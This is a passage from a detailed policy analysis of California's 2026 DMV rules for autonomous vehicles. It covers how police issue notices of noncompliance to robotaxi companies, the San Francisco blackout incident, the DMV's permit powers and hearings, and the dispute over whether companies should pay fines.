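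Manufacturers won more on the information requests. In April the DMV had proposed giving them 72 hours to answer a Preliminary Information Notice and ten business days to answer a Request for Information. Manufacturers said this was too short to investigate an incident properly. The December text replaced these deadlines with "a good faith effort" to respond within a reasonable time, although the DMV can still set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. The DMV also removed running a red light from its examples of incidents that require a fast answer.

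The April list of events that could lead to a Request for Information included the receipt of a notice of noncompliance. The industry argued that the DMV should investigate substantiated incidents, such as a violation of the Vehicle Code, and the DMV also deleted most of this list. Receiving a notice remained a ground for a Preliminary Information Notice, and a Vehicle Code violation for a full request, so the agency could still follow up on what an officer reported.

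The changes to delivery made the notice easier to use and did the public little harm, but the softer deadlines are a real concession to companies. A ticketed human driver must respond by a set date, while a company questioned about the same violation has a "reasonable time" and may have to argue with the DMV about what that means.

### The San Francisco blackout

Comments on the December text closed on December 18. Two days later, a large power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. The California State Assembly paper reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though one car may account for several of them.

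Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of the calls. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's chief executive personally to demand that it take the robotaxis off the streets. The cars finished their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo later updated its software to handle dead traffic signals better.

A notice of noncompliance would have helped little that night. An officer could have reported a car for blocking a lane, but that would not have moved it. The city needed someone at Waymo to answer the phone. AB 1777's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls would not take effect until July, and the dispatcher waited on hold for more than 50 minutes.

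The DMV's April proposal would have required companies applying to test driverless cars to state how quickly they could retrieve a stranded vehicle, how many retrieval staff they had and where those staff were. The agency dropped this requirement on December 3, seventeen days before the blackout. Commenters had said that the figures changed too often, and the DMV noted that it could still ask about particular incidents. It did not restore the requirement in January, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026).

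Staffing figures on a testing application would have let the DMV see in advance whether a company had enough people to clear a large number of stopped cars. With a Request for Information, the DMV can find this out only after something has gone wrong. The figures would not have prevented the blackout, however, and Waymo's paid service ran under a deployment permit rather than a testing permit.

### The second revision and adoption

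The DMV published its second revision on January 21, 2026. The revision mainly added dates for the new data reports, to give companies time to set them up. It did not change the notice, the information requests or the permit restrictions.

The revision also loosened the wording on the "safety case", a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The December text had called for a description of a "completed" safety case. Commenters objected that a company keeps revising its case while it develops the system, and the DMV removed the word. The DMV also clarified that companies could explain how their evidence supports the case without submitting all the evidence, which can be technical and very long.

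The DMV announced on April 28 that it had adopted the rules. It called them "the most comprehensive AV regulations in the nation", and its director, Steve Gordon, said they would support the industry's growth while making manufacturers more accountable.

### The rest of the package

The notice is only a small part of the rules. Much of the rest covers emergencies, the people who assist driverless cars remotely, data, and trucks.

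**Emergencies.** AB 1777's 30-second limit applies both to the voice link in the car and to a dedicated phone line, which a company must staff whenever its AVs are on public roads. Whoever answers must be able to see what the car is doing. The two-minute limit for geofencing messages applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, so a car in heavy traffic may take longer to leave the area. The DMV first proposed broader duties but narrowed them to match AB 1777 after commenters objected.

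**Remote staff.** A remote driver can steer or brake the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant only gives it information or advice. Both need a driving licence. The DMV has confirmed that it can be a foreign one, so companies can employ these people abroad. The April proposal would have required a DMV permit for each of them. In December the agency dropped this requirement for assistants, because they do not drive and often change jobs. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of robotaxis.

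In 2024 the DMV wanted monthly and more detailed disengagement reports. The industry replied that test drivers often take over for routine reasons that have little to do with safety, and the DMV abolished the reports. Companies now report miles driven, certain system failures and "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. They must also send the DMV their crash reports, whichever permit they hold.

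The definition of an immobilization may exclude much of what happened in the blackout. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes does not count if it then drives on by itself or with a remote assistant's advice. When a stop counts, the company must report how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

Companies also report hard braking, but only under testing permits and only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The 2024 draft would have covered braking of about the same force on any public road. The DMV narrowed the requirement after companies warned that reports of large numbers of harmless events could mislead the public. As a result, the agency gets no routine braking reports from Waymo's paid service.

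A company must complete 50,000 test miles with ordinary vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, before it can test without a driver, and the same number again before deployment. For heavy vehicles, up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage can come from other states. Vehicles designed for low speeds need only 10,000.

The rules end the ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. They still exclude moving vans and trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. On local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, a driverless truck must be on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and charging stations. Despite objections, the DMV kept this restriction, citing residential streets and school zones, but it no longer asks companies to list every route. Buses with up to 15 seats can carry passengers if a public body or university runs them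 or is a partner in the service.

### When each part took effect

The DMV's announcement said that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow, without listing them. The regulatory documents and AB 1777 give most of the dates:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| April 28, 2026 | Companies could apply for permits for heavy vehicles |
| July 1, 2026 | Notices of noncompliance, the 30-second emergency response and geofencing messages |
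| About August 26, 2026 | New data reports for cars on testing permits, 120 days after the rules took effect |
| September 30, 2026 | First quarterly data reports for deployed cars |

The last two dates are based on the assumption that the rules as a whole took effect on the day they were adopted. Neither revision gave a later start date for the mileage thresholds, the requirements for remote staff or the power to restrict a permit, so these presumably applied from April 28. The Assembly paper gives January 1, 2026, as the date police start issuing notices, but this must be a mistake, because the DMV had not adopted the rules by then and both revised texts give July 1.

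## How police issue a notice and what the company must do

The adopted rules kept the two matching sections on the notice. Section 227.68 of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars operating under testing permits, and section 228.42 of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars operating under deployment permits. Police fill in the same form, OL 325, for both, so an officer does not need to know which permit a robotaxi has.

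A peace officer who "observes" an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance may issue a notice. Neither section limits the notice to moving violations, although the California DMV's April announcement presented it as a response to them. An officer could also issue one for a robotaxi driving itself with a broken brake light.

### At a traffic stop

Once the car has pulled over, the officer must give their name and department. The officer must also follow section 2806.5 of the Vehicle Code, which requires police to explain why they made a stop before they ask questions about the violation. The rules do not specify who should hear this explanation when the car is empty. The obvious choice is the company's remote staff, whom the officer can reach through the car's voice device or the company's emergency phone line.

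California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), memo AVIM 2026-002 to companies, says an officer "may interact" with the remote operator to announce that a notice is coming, so this conversation is optional. If a remote driver is handling the car, that person must obey the officer during the stop and not move the car until the officer gives permission.

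The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or may give it to a company representative who comes to the scene. Where the papers are kept varies by company, and each company must describe the location in its First Responder Interaction Plan, the successor to the 2018 law enforcement interaction plan. An officer in a city with several robotaxi companies therefore has several plans to learn.

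### What goes on the form

Both sections require the officer to enter six things:

- confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged
- the alleged violation
- the date
- the time
- the location
- the licence plate number

The last five are much the same as on an ordinary ticket. The first is harder because the officer has to establish what was driving the car at the time of the violation. A remote driver could have been steering, so an empty driver's seat doesn't prove that the software was driving.

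A light or display in the cabin must show when the self-driving system is on. The California DMV first proposed that people outside the car also be able to see and understand this indicator, and that it show when the car was going to stay stopped. The DMV dropped both requirements after the industry objected. In its final statement, it said that vehicle equipment is a federal matter and that state requirements beyond the existing statute could hold back innovation.

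SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the DMV that it was "disappointed" and that the deletions made emergencies more dangerous. It was mainly concerned about the safety of emergency crews, but the deletions also affect traffic enforcement. An officer who has stopped a robotaxi can look inside, but the display shows what the car is doing at that moment, not what it was doing at the red light.

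The company's plan must explain how to tell whether a car is in self-driving mode, according to the California State Assembly paper. The officer can also ask the remote staff, who work for the company the notice is about. A false answer would be risky for them because the DMV can later demand the car's data, but the officer cannot check the answer at the roadside.

### When there is no stop

An officer who is on foot or heading to another call may be unable to pull over a robotaxi that runs a red light. In that case, the officer must provide copies of the notice to the DMV and to the company, at the address in the company's plan, within 72 hours of the incident.

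An officer cannot check the cabin display of a car that has driven away, but can phone the company. According to FindLaw's copy of section 38751, the company's emergency line must be free for public agencies, and peace officers are among the officials it serves. However, the Legislature created the line for emergencies, so an officer may hesitate to use it to ask about a rolling stop.

The DMV's memo on this procedure mentions the copy for the company but not the one for the DMV, perhaps because it was written for companies. The regulation requires both copies, and a memo cannot change that requirement.

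It is also unclear how the officer should send the copies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked the DMV to have police issue notices electronically to the company and the agency at once. The DMV answered that the rules allow both manufacturers and peace officers to submit electronically. But the adopted sections set up an electronic template only for manufacturers. They require the officer only to send the copy to an address, and the DMV's explanation refers to mailing it.

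### The company's deadlines

The company must submit the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the form for "priority review". An officer may do so if the car's driving "reasonably led the officer to believe" that it presented "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others".

The threshold is low because the officer needs only a reasonable belief that there is a potential danger. Running a red light at a busy junction would almost always qualify, but an illegal U-turn on an empty street at four in the morning might not. The Assembly paper describes the test as "clear and potential" danger, which would be stricter, but the adopted text uses "or" instead of "and".

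A priority mark shortens only the company's part of the process. If there was no traffic stop, the officer still has 72 hours to send the notice. Neither section gives the DMV a deadline for the review.

The company files through an online system. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the agency gives permit holders login details, and the company names each file with a permit-type code, the time and the date. The company fills in a template with set fields and does not necessarily submit a scan of the officer's form. Both sections let the company provide "the notice and/or information related to the incident".

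The DMV may therefore see only the company's typed version of what the officer wrote. The DMV's stated reason for the template was that standard fields are easier to sort and count than handwriting. But after a traffic stop, the agency may have no original to check the company's version against, so it could easily miss a mistake or a softened description.

AB 1777 set no penalty for a company that fails to pass on a notice, but the DMV warned in its memo that it may restrict, suspend or revoke a driverless testing or deployment permit over a late submission.

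### When a company receives a notice

The rules count the 72 hours from receipt of the notice, while the statute by default counts them from issuance. The rules do not define "receipt". A company clearly receives a notice when an officer hands it to a representative or when it arrives by mail. If an officer leaves the notice in an empty car, the company could receive it at that moment, because it runs the car and chose the place for the papers, or only when an employee finds it.

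The wording of the rules suggests that the company receives the notice at the earlier moment, during the roadside stop. Under the subsection on data, the California DMV may require recordings of a stop "through the conclusion of the peace officer interaction and receipt of the Notice". This makes most sense if receipt happens at the roadside, where the car's cameras can record it. The DMV's instruction that companies keep the storage place accessible also suggests that leaving the form there counts as delivery.

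The rule's history favours the later reading. Manufacturers asked for the change to gain time. If they receive a notice as soon as the officer leaves it in the car, the change gained them only minutes at traffic stops, where the officer issues and delivers the form in quick succession. They would have gained more time only on mailed notices, although mail was the example they gave. The earlier reading would also be harsh on a company if a passenger took the form before any employee saw it, because the deadline would already be running.

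A cautious company can avoid the dispute by counting the deadline from the stop. It will usually know that police have pulled over one of its cars, and it can send the DMV the incident information before anyone retrieves the paper notice. But it may not know about a priority mark unless the officer tells the remote staff.

### An example: a near miss at a red light

Suppose that at 9:10 p.m. on a Tuesday a robotaxi runs a red light and stops a yard short of a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A police officer in the next lane sees the violation and pulls the car over.

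At 9:13 the officer uses the car's voice device to reach a remote assistant, gives their name, department and reason for the stop, and asks whether the car was driving itself. The assistant confirms it was. On the form, the officer enters section 21453 of the Vehicle Code, the red-light law, along with the date, time, location and plate number. The officer also marks the form for priority review because the pedestrian was clearly in danger. At 9:25 the officer leaves the form with the registration papers and lets the car go.

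The robotaxi carries passengers for the rest of the evening and returns to its depot at 3:30 a.m., where a cleaner finds the form at 4:00.

The first two rows of the table show the company's deadline under each reading of "receipt". The other two cover different situations, one in which a company representative comes to the scene and one in which the officer is on foot, cannot stop the car and mails the copies late on Friday afternoon.

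| Delivery | Company receives the notice | Deadline with priority mark | Deadline without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form left in the car, counted from when the officer leaves it | Tuesday, 9:25 p.m. | Wednesday, 9:25 p.m. | Friday, 9:25 p.m. |
| Form left in the car, counted from when the cleaner finds it | Wednesday, 4:00 a.m. | Thursday, 4:00 a.m. | Saturday, 4:00 a.m. |
| Officer hands the form to a representative | Tuesday, 9:50 p.m. | Wednesday, 9:50 p.m. | Friday, 9:50 p.m. |
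| No stop, and the mail arrives on Monday | Monday, 11:00 a.m. | Tuesday, 11:00 a.m. | Thursday, 11:00 a.m. |

The meaning of "receipt" makes a difference of about six and a half hours here, and it would matter more if the cleaner overlooked the form for a few days. Mail causes a much longer delay. Even if the notice is marked as a priority, the company could wait until the following Tuesday to report a near miss, and the DMV's copy from the officer might not arrive before Monday.

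The notice does not take the car off the road in any of these versions. Other cars with the same software also keep driving unless the company decides to act on what its remote assistant heard at 9:13.

### Whether the DMV gets a copy

The adopted text kept the revised drafts' wording on copies, under which police must give the DMV a copy of a notice unless they issue it at a traffic stop. The California State Assembly paper's objection that police need not give the DMV a copy is therefore right only about traffic stops. The paper adds that an officer has no clear way to check with the DMV that the company has submitted a notice.

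The objection is serious for stops, because the only form may be in a car owned by the company accused of the violation. When the officer mails the notice instead, the DMV already has a copy, and the company's submission mostly repeats it. The DMV therefore has a weaker check on stops, even though those are the cases where an officer has been able to inspect the car and question the remote staff.

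The DMV may have wanted to spare officers extra paperwork at the roadside, though its final statement does not give that reason. The electronic notice that the carmakers' alliance proposed would have solved the problem without a second form. A police department can still solve it by sending the DMV a copy of the notice after every stop, since the rules do not forbid this.

### Who gets cited when a person is involved

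If a robotaxi has an empty front seat and no remote driver, the notice goes to the manufacturer, and any passengers are not held responsible. DMV spokesman Groveman explained in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that this is because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting an AV's behaviour. The table applies the rules to other cases, where a licensed person could also be at fault.

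| Situation | Notice to the manufacturer | Ticket to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car using driver assistance | No | Yes, the driver |
| Level 3 car driving itself | Yes | Probably, the person in the driver's seat |
| Level 3 car with the system off | No | Yes, the driver |
| Test car driving itself with a safety driver | Yes | Yes, the safety driver |
| Driverless car acting on a remote assistant's advice | Yes | No |
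| Car under a remote driver's control | Probably not | Possibly, the remote driver |

It is hard to tell which cars are Level 2. The DMV starts with the manufacturer's description of its system but can reject it based on other evidence, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage. An officer can check more quickly by looking at the registration card, which must identify an AV as autonomous but cannot show whether the system was on.

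The definition of the notice fits a Level 3 vehicle if the system was driving, and the form has an entry for a human driver. The DMV limited the emergency geofencing rules to driverless cars after the carmakers' alliance raised the problem of privately owned Level 3 vehicles. It put no such limit on the notice, which suggests that it meant to include them.

The person in the driver's seat can probably be ticketed too, because section 38750 makes that person the operator even while the system drives. That person could argue that the DMV's rules define a "driver" as someone driving when the car is *not* in autonomous mode. LegiScan's record of an early version of AB 1777 includes a sentence on this point, but section 38752 does not. The adopted rules do not prevent an officer from issuing both a ticket and a notice.

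Whether ticketing the driver is fair would depend on what happened. If the system misread a traffic light, the manufacturer should hear about it. If the system alerted the driver to take over and the driver ignored it, a ticket makes more sense. The officer will mostly have to rely on the driver's account, and the driver has an obvious reason to blame the car.

If a car is privately owned, the notice may never reach the manufacturer. After a stop, the officer leaves the notice with the registration papers, which are probably in the owner's glovebox. The DMV's rules require manufacturers, not owners, to report, so the owner can throw the notice away. Mercedes-Benz, for example, would then have nothing to forward, and the DMV would have no copy. The officer could avoid this by also mailing the notice to the company, but the rules don't require that after a stop.

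The adopted rules still require the test driver to obey traffic law whether or not the car is driving itself, so an officer can write the driver an ordinary ticket. The officer can also issue a notice, and the DMV's filing instructions include a file name for notices about cars tested with a driver.

A ticket to a test driver may have more serious consequences than a notice to a robotaxi company. A person with more than one violation point on their licence cannot qualify as a test driver, and a company must immediately remove a driver who no longer qualifies. A test driver could therefore lose the job after two minor convictions, whereas the rules set no number of notices at which a robotaxi company loses its permit.

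The notice applies even if a car makes an illegal turn because a remote assistant gave it bad advice, since the software is still driving.

A car controlled by a remote driver fits neither of the DMV's definitions of driving mode. A car is in autonomous mode when its automated system performs the driving task, and in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat controls it. The notice covers only violations in autonomous mode, so an officer apparently cannot use it for a remotely driven car. The definitions are unclear when the remote driver does only part of the task, such as braking while the software steers.

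The definition of a driver covers a natural person who drives the car when it is not in autonomous mode. The remote driver seems to meet that definition, so police could in principle write them a ticket. But the remote driver may be hundreds of miles away or in another country and cannot sign a form at the roadside. An officer who doesn't know about the remote driver will probably issue a notice, which the company could then contest by arguing that its employee ran the light.

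### Videos and reports from the public

The words "observing" in the statute and "observes" in the rules both seem to exclude a bystander's video. A live traffic camera feed is less clear, because the officer sees the event as it happens and the rules do not require the officer to be on the street.

Even if an officer can issue a notice based on a recording, the officer may run out of time. Without a traffic stop, copies of the notice are due within 72 hours of the incident, regardless of when the officer learned of it. An officer who first sees a video of the incident four days later has missed the deadline.

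A citizen's report with no video is even weaker evidence, since the officer has observed nothing. Both kinds of evidence can still be useful, because the adopted rules let the DMV question a company after a credible outside report. A resident with a video can go straight to the DMV, and an officer who cannot issue a notice can send the agency the same material.

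## What the DMV can do after a notice

The DMV does not have to act on a notice. If it does, it can demand data from the company or restrict, suspend, or revoke the company's permit. The section numbers below come from Article 3.8, which covers deployment permits. Article 3.7 gives the agency similar powers over testing permits.

### Demands for data and explanations

Under section 228.42(g), the DMV may require "supplemental information" about the incident described in a notice. The DMV lists recordings of the stop, camera footage marked to show what the system was tracking, and driving data such as braking commands. It can use this evidence to check most of what an officer alleges. If an officer alleges that a car ran a red light, the footage should show the colour of the light, and the commands should show whether the software tried to brake.

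The audio and video on the list begin when the officer starts the stop, which is after the violation. The list only gives examples, so the DMV can ask for earlier footage, but the company may no longer have it. A company must keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash for three years, but Article 3.8 has no such requirement for a violation without a crash. If the officer mails the notice, the recordings could be gone before the company knows that anyone wants them.

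The DMV can also send a Preliminary Information Notice under section 228.44 to ask the company what happened and where, which software version the car was running, and what the company has done about the problem. It can also tell the company to identify "all incidents of the type described". This may be the agency's most useful request, because an officer might see only one car make an illegal turn, while the company can search its records for every similar turn by its fleet.

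A Request for Information under section 228.46 covers nearly the same list in more depth, including a "full" description of the incident and "all" contributing factors. According to the California DMV's final statement, the agency can also use the request to obtain a description of the company's safety case.

Both sections give companies a "reasonable time" to answer, a change manufacturers won in December. Only section 228.44 expressly lets the DMV set a shorter deadline when it believes there may be an imminent hazard. Under the order adopting that section, running a red light appears to be one of the incidents that can justify a shorter deadline, although the December draft had dropped this example.

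Under section 228.24, the DMV can act against a company's permit if the company doesn't answer a request, or doesn't answer "in the time or manner specified". But if a company only has to answer within a reasonable time, it may have no specified deadline to miss. The DMV could put a date in each request, but the company could then argue that the date was unreasonable.

A company risks more by answering falsely than by answering late. The DMV can suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in any submission, and can do so immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its self-driving system.

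### Operational restrictions

Section 228.22 contains the intermediate penalties that the DMV lacked before 2026. The California State Assembly paper compares them to the fleet cut that Cruise accepted voluntarily in 2023. In the adopted text, California DMV lists four kinds of restriction:

- fewer cars on the road each day, in all or part of the company's territory
- a smaller operational design domain, for example by area, weather or road type (the kind of limit at issue in the November 2026 freeway order)
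- shorter hours
- a test driver or support person in the car

The list is not exhaustive, so the DMV could probably also impose a lower top speed. A restriction is supposed to "address or mitigate" the problem that prompted it, and some restrictions suit traffic violations better than others. If the cars misread one type of junction, the DMV can keep them away from those junctions while the company fixes the software. Halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of violations, but each remaining car would still make the same mistake.

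Requiring a test driver would remove most of the commercial reason for running a robotaxi. It would also give police a driver to ticket, whereas a support person in the back seat would not.

To restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit, the DMV needs one of the ten legal grounds listed in section 228.24(a). They include violating section 38750 and failing to comply with Article 3.8. Breaking an ordinary traffic law, such as the red-light rule in section 21453, is not one of them.

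The DMV would probably have to rely on section 228.24(a)(7), which applies when it has "good cause to find" that a company's conduct poses an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. A series of notices for running red lights could support such a finding. A series of notices for stopping in bus lanes would be harder to use, even if the cars did it every day.

Covington points out that the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk". Subsection (a)(7) also refers to AV "testing", although it appears in the rules for deployed cars. Covington's briefing treats the power as covering both testing and deployment, which is almost certainly what the DMV intended, but a company fighting for its permit might still argue otherwise.

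### Suspension and revocation

The DMV can suspend or revoke the permit on the same ten grounds. The company must then stop deploying the affected vehicles with the self-driving feature switched on. Section 228.24(c) requires the DMV to lift a revocation on the same terms as a suspension, once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

The DMV can immediately suspend, revoke or restrict a permit for some problems, including self-driving functions that the company did not disclose in its application and an open federal recall of the self-driving system. A suspension over a recall applies only to the recalled vehicles. The ground most relevant to a notice is an "imminent hazard", which the DMV defines as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury will occur or get worse if the cars keep running as before until an investigation is complete.

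That standard is much harder to meet than the one for priority review. In the earlier example of a near miss at a red light, the officer could certainly mark the form, but whether the DMV could suspend the permit that week would depend on the cause. If the software had failed to recognise a common type of traffic light, every car in the fleet might make the same mistake the next day, and the DMV would have a strong case. If mud on one camera had caused the error, cleaning the camera might be enough.

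The standard also seems higher than in the previous rules, which let the DMV suspend a deployment permit immediately if it decided that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". In its final statement, the DMV explains that the new wording matches thresholds used by the US Department of Transportation. The agency can thus now impose milder penalties, but it gave up some of its freedom to act immediately. Even a light restriction, such as keeping cars off one street, requires 30 days' notice unless the DMV finds an imminent hazard or has another ground for immediate action.

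Notices can also matter when a company wants to expand. Under section 228.12, a company must get an amended permit before it operates in a new area, on a new type of road or at a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. The DMV may refuse if it finds that the company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. The company has 60 days to ask for a hearing but cannot make the change in the meantime. For a growing robotaxi company, a refusal could be a more realistic threat than losing its existing permit.

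### Hearings and time limits

The procedure in section 228.26 depends on whether the DMV's order takes effect immediately.

| Step | Order with advance notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice | 30 days before the order takes effect | None |
| Company asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order, to be heard before it takes effect | Within 5 days of receiving the order |
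| DMV holds the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| If the DMV has not ruled yet | It must postpone the order | The order stays in force |

Suppose a company receives an order on March 1 that takes effect on March 31, after 30 days' notice. The company has until March 11 to request a hearing. The request alone does not postpone the order, but the DMV must put the order on hold if it has not held the hearing and ruled by March 31. The company can then keep operating as before until the DMV decides.

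An immediate order that arrives on March 1 takes effect that day. If the company asks on March 6 for a hearing, the DMV must hold it by March 27, and the cars stay off the road or under restriction in the meantime. Section 228.26 sets no deadline for the ruling. After a hearing on a refused application, the DMV has 30 days to rule. If the same limit applies here, the company could wait until April 26 for a decision.

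The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints a DMV officer or employee to do it, so the agency that issued the order also decides whether it was justified. The hearing can consider only the grounds listed in section 228.24. A company could therefore accept that its cars made eight illegal turns but argue that the turns did not amount to an unreasonable risk.

The previous rules required a company challenging an immediate suspension to "show cause" why the suspension should not continue. The DMV deleted that sentence, so the rules no longer expressly put the burden on the company.

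The hearing may also be the company's first formal chance to dispute the notices themselves. AB 1777 does not specify how a company can contest a notice, and Section 228.42 does not add a procedure. If the DMV files a notice and takes no action, the company has no order to appeal, and the allegation stays on file untested.

### How a company gets a restriction lifted

To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data to the DMV describing how it has addressed the "deficiencies" that led to the restriction. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV added similar wording on lifting suspensions and revocations after manufacturers complained that they had no clear way to return to the road.

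After a software fault, a convincing submission would probably identify the cause, show that the corrected version handles the same situation and confirm that every car has received the update. The rules do not mention any of this, nor do they specify a test, a number of clean miles or a waiting period. They also set no deadline for the DMV to consider the data, so a company that corrects a fault in two days could wait two months for a decision.

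The previous rules required a suspended company to have "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". Section 228.24(c) instead refers to verifying that the company "has described" how it addressed them. A description alone is not enough, because the next sentence requires the DMV to be satisfied that the company has addressed them.

A company must also tell the owners of affected vehicles about a restriction, suspension or revocation and the reason for it. This would matter to people who had bought a Level 3 Mercedes-Benz, but a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet would have no other owners to notify.

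### What the rules leave to the DMV's judgement

The rules set no number of notices that triggers an investigation or a penalty. The DMV has no deadline for reading a notice, even one marked for priority review, and does not have to tell the officer what it did with the notice. The sections on data, information requests and restrictions all use "may", so the DMV can choose whether to use these powers. Under AB 1777, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, so the DMV has to make its case from the evidence.

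The best argument for this freedom is that counting notices is a poor way to judge a fleet. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year. Nearly 1,900 people driving 12,000 miles a year each would cover the same distance. If they were all careful enough to get only one ticket every 20 years, the group would still get more than 90 tickets a year. It would reach the DMV's threshold for suspending one human driver, four points in 12 months, by the middle of January.

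The count would also depend on the police, because officers choose whether to issue a notice. A company working in a heavily patrolled city would get more notices than one in the suburbs. Twenty notices might come from a single software fault that the company has already corrected, while one notice might reveal a dangerous fault in every car. An official can distinguish these cases better by looking at the data than by applying a points table.

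One argument against giving the DMV discretion is that it has rarely acted against AV companies. It may investigate but does not have to, and without a threshold or a deadline, outsiders cannot easily show that it neglected its job. Companies also have reason to dislike the uncertainty, since they cannot know how many notices are too many, whereas human drivers can look up the limit that applies to them.

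The problems with counting are good reasons not to set the penalty in advance, but they don't justify letting the DMV ignore a notice. The rules could have required the department to review every priority notice within a deadline, for example 30 days, and record a decision, while leaving the penalty open.

A threshold based on notices per mile would also avoid the worst problem with a simple count. Under section 228.40, companies with deployment permits report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV can calculate each company's notices per million miles. Differences in policing would still distort the comparison, but a sudden rise in one company's rate in one city would be a reasonable trigger for a Request for Information.

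### When a car may break traffic law for safety

Under section 228.08(a)(12), a company applying for a deployment permit must certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. The company must also certify that it will update the software by the date any relevant change in traffic law takes effect, so it cannot defend a violation by explaining that its cars were still following the old law.

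The exception exists because strictly obeying traffic law is sometimes dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a stopped truck on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. It waits, then crosses the line, passes the truck and returns to its lane. An officer sees this and issues a notice for crossing the line.

If the truck had broken down just past a blind bend, the company would have a good argument for not waiting behind it. Cars coming round the bend might not have time to stop, which could put the passengers at risk of a rear-end collision. The company could give the DMV camera footage showing that the oncoming lane was clear, along with the speeds and distances of the vehicles behind.

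The argument is much weaker if the truck was unloading furniture on a quiet, straight street, where waiting would have been slow but safe. The company might reply that other drivers may swerve around a stopped robotaxi, or that it could block an ambulance. Both are possible, but if such general risks were enough, the exception would cover almost any overtaking. "Necessary" suggests that the car had no lawful option that was about as safe, such as waiting with its hazard lights on.

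In a third version, a cyclist is coming the other way. Crossing the line might protect the passengers from a collision from behind but endanger the cyclist. The exception covers the safety of occupants "and/or other road users" but gives no guidance on what to do when their interests conflict.

A human driver decides on the spot whether to cross, but a robotaxi's engineers have made at least part of that decision beforehand, by programming or training the system to cross under certain conditions. The DMV can ask what those conditions are. If it learns from the car's records that the car moves out after 40 seconds behind any stationary vehicle, regardless of traffic, the company will struggle to describe the manoeuvre as a safety measure.

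The exception qualifies what the company certified about its design but does not change the Vehicle Code, so the officer can still issue the notice and the car may still have broken the law. It helps the company later, if the DMV suggests that the certification was false or that the driving posed an unreasonable risk. The rules don't define "necessary", so the DMV would first decide whether the exception applied, and the company could challenge that decision at a hearing on its permit.

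### Whether the public can see notices

The rules do not require the DMV to publish notices, the companies' replies or its own conclusions. Anyone who wants them would have to request them under the California Public Records Act.

Under Section 227.74, which covers both testing and deployment, a company that submits an application or other data requested by the DMV must also provide a version with confidential business information removed, and justify what it removed. Confidential information includes trade secrets and anything else the Act exempts. The redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the Act, so its release is possible but not guaranteed.

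The notice should be easier to get than the data behind it, because the date, place, licence plate and alleged violation are unlikely to be trade secrets. Sensor recordings and explanations of how the software makes decisions are much more likely to be heavily redacted. Section 227.74 may not apply to a notice, which begins as a police form and only later becomes a company's submission. A reporter could also request the notice from the police department that issued it, if the department kept a copy.

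The DMV's conclusions may be harder to find. If the DMV reads a notice and decides to do nothing, the rules do not require it to record why. After a hearing, it must make findings, but section 228.26 requires it to notify only the manufacturer.

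## The dispute over fines, and what other states and countries do

The DMV can take a robotaxi company off the road, but neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's rules make the company pay anything when an officer reports one of its cars. A human driver who runs the same red light typically owes $486. Critics think this is too lenient on the companies.

### The case for a fine

The Teamsters are the loudest critics, and in 2024 they mocked the notice as a courtesy note. After the San Bruno stop, Hussain reported in *Can driverless cars get tickets?* that the union thought AB 1777 takes California "backward".

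The California State Assembly paper of June 2026 carries more weight because committee staff, who have no jobs to protect, wrote it. It contrasts a notice that has "no specified penalties" with a ticket that can cost a person money and eventually lead to the loss of a licence. That contrast is a little unfair, since the DMV can suspend a company's permit too. The paper does not recommend a fine, and its conclusion counts the notice among the state's useful new tools.

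Local News Matters' *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) quotes Ting saying the bill would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". That describes the version with tickets much better than the one that passed.

The unfairness is clearest in ride-hailing. An Uber driver who breaks a traffic law gets a fine and a point on their driving record, while Waymo, which competes for the same passengers, only has to forward a notice to the DMV. Critics can also argue that a fine follows automatically from a conviction, whereas the DMV has to decide to act against a permit.

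### What the DMV and the companies answer

The DMV responds that it has a bigger penalty than fines. The department may restrict or suspend a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer can't correct a problem or the violations continue, its spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

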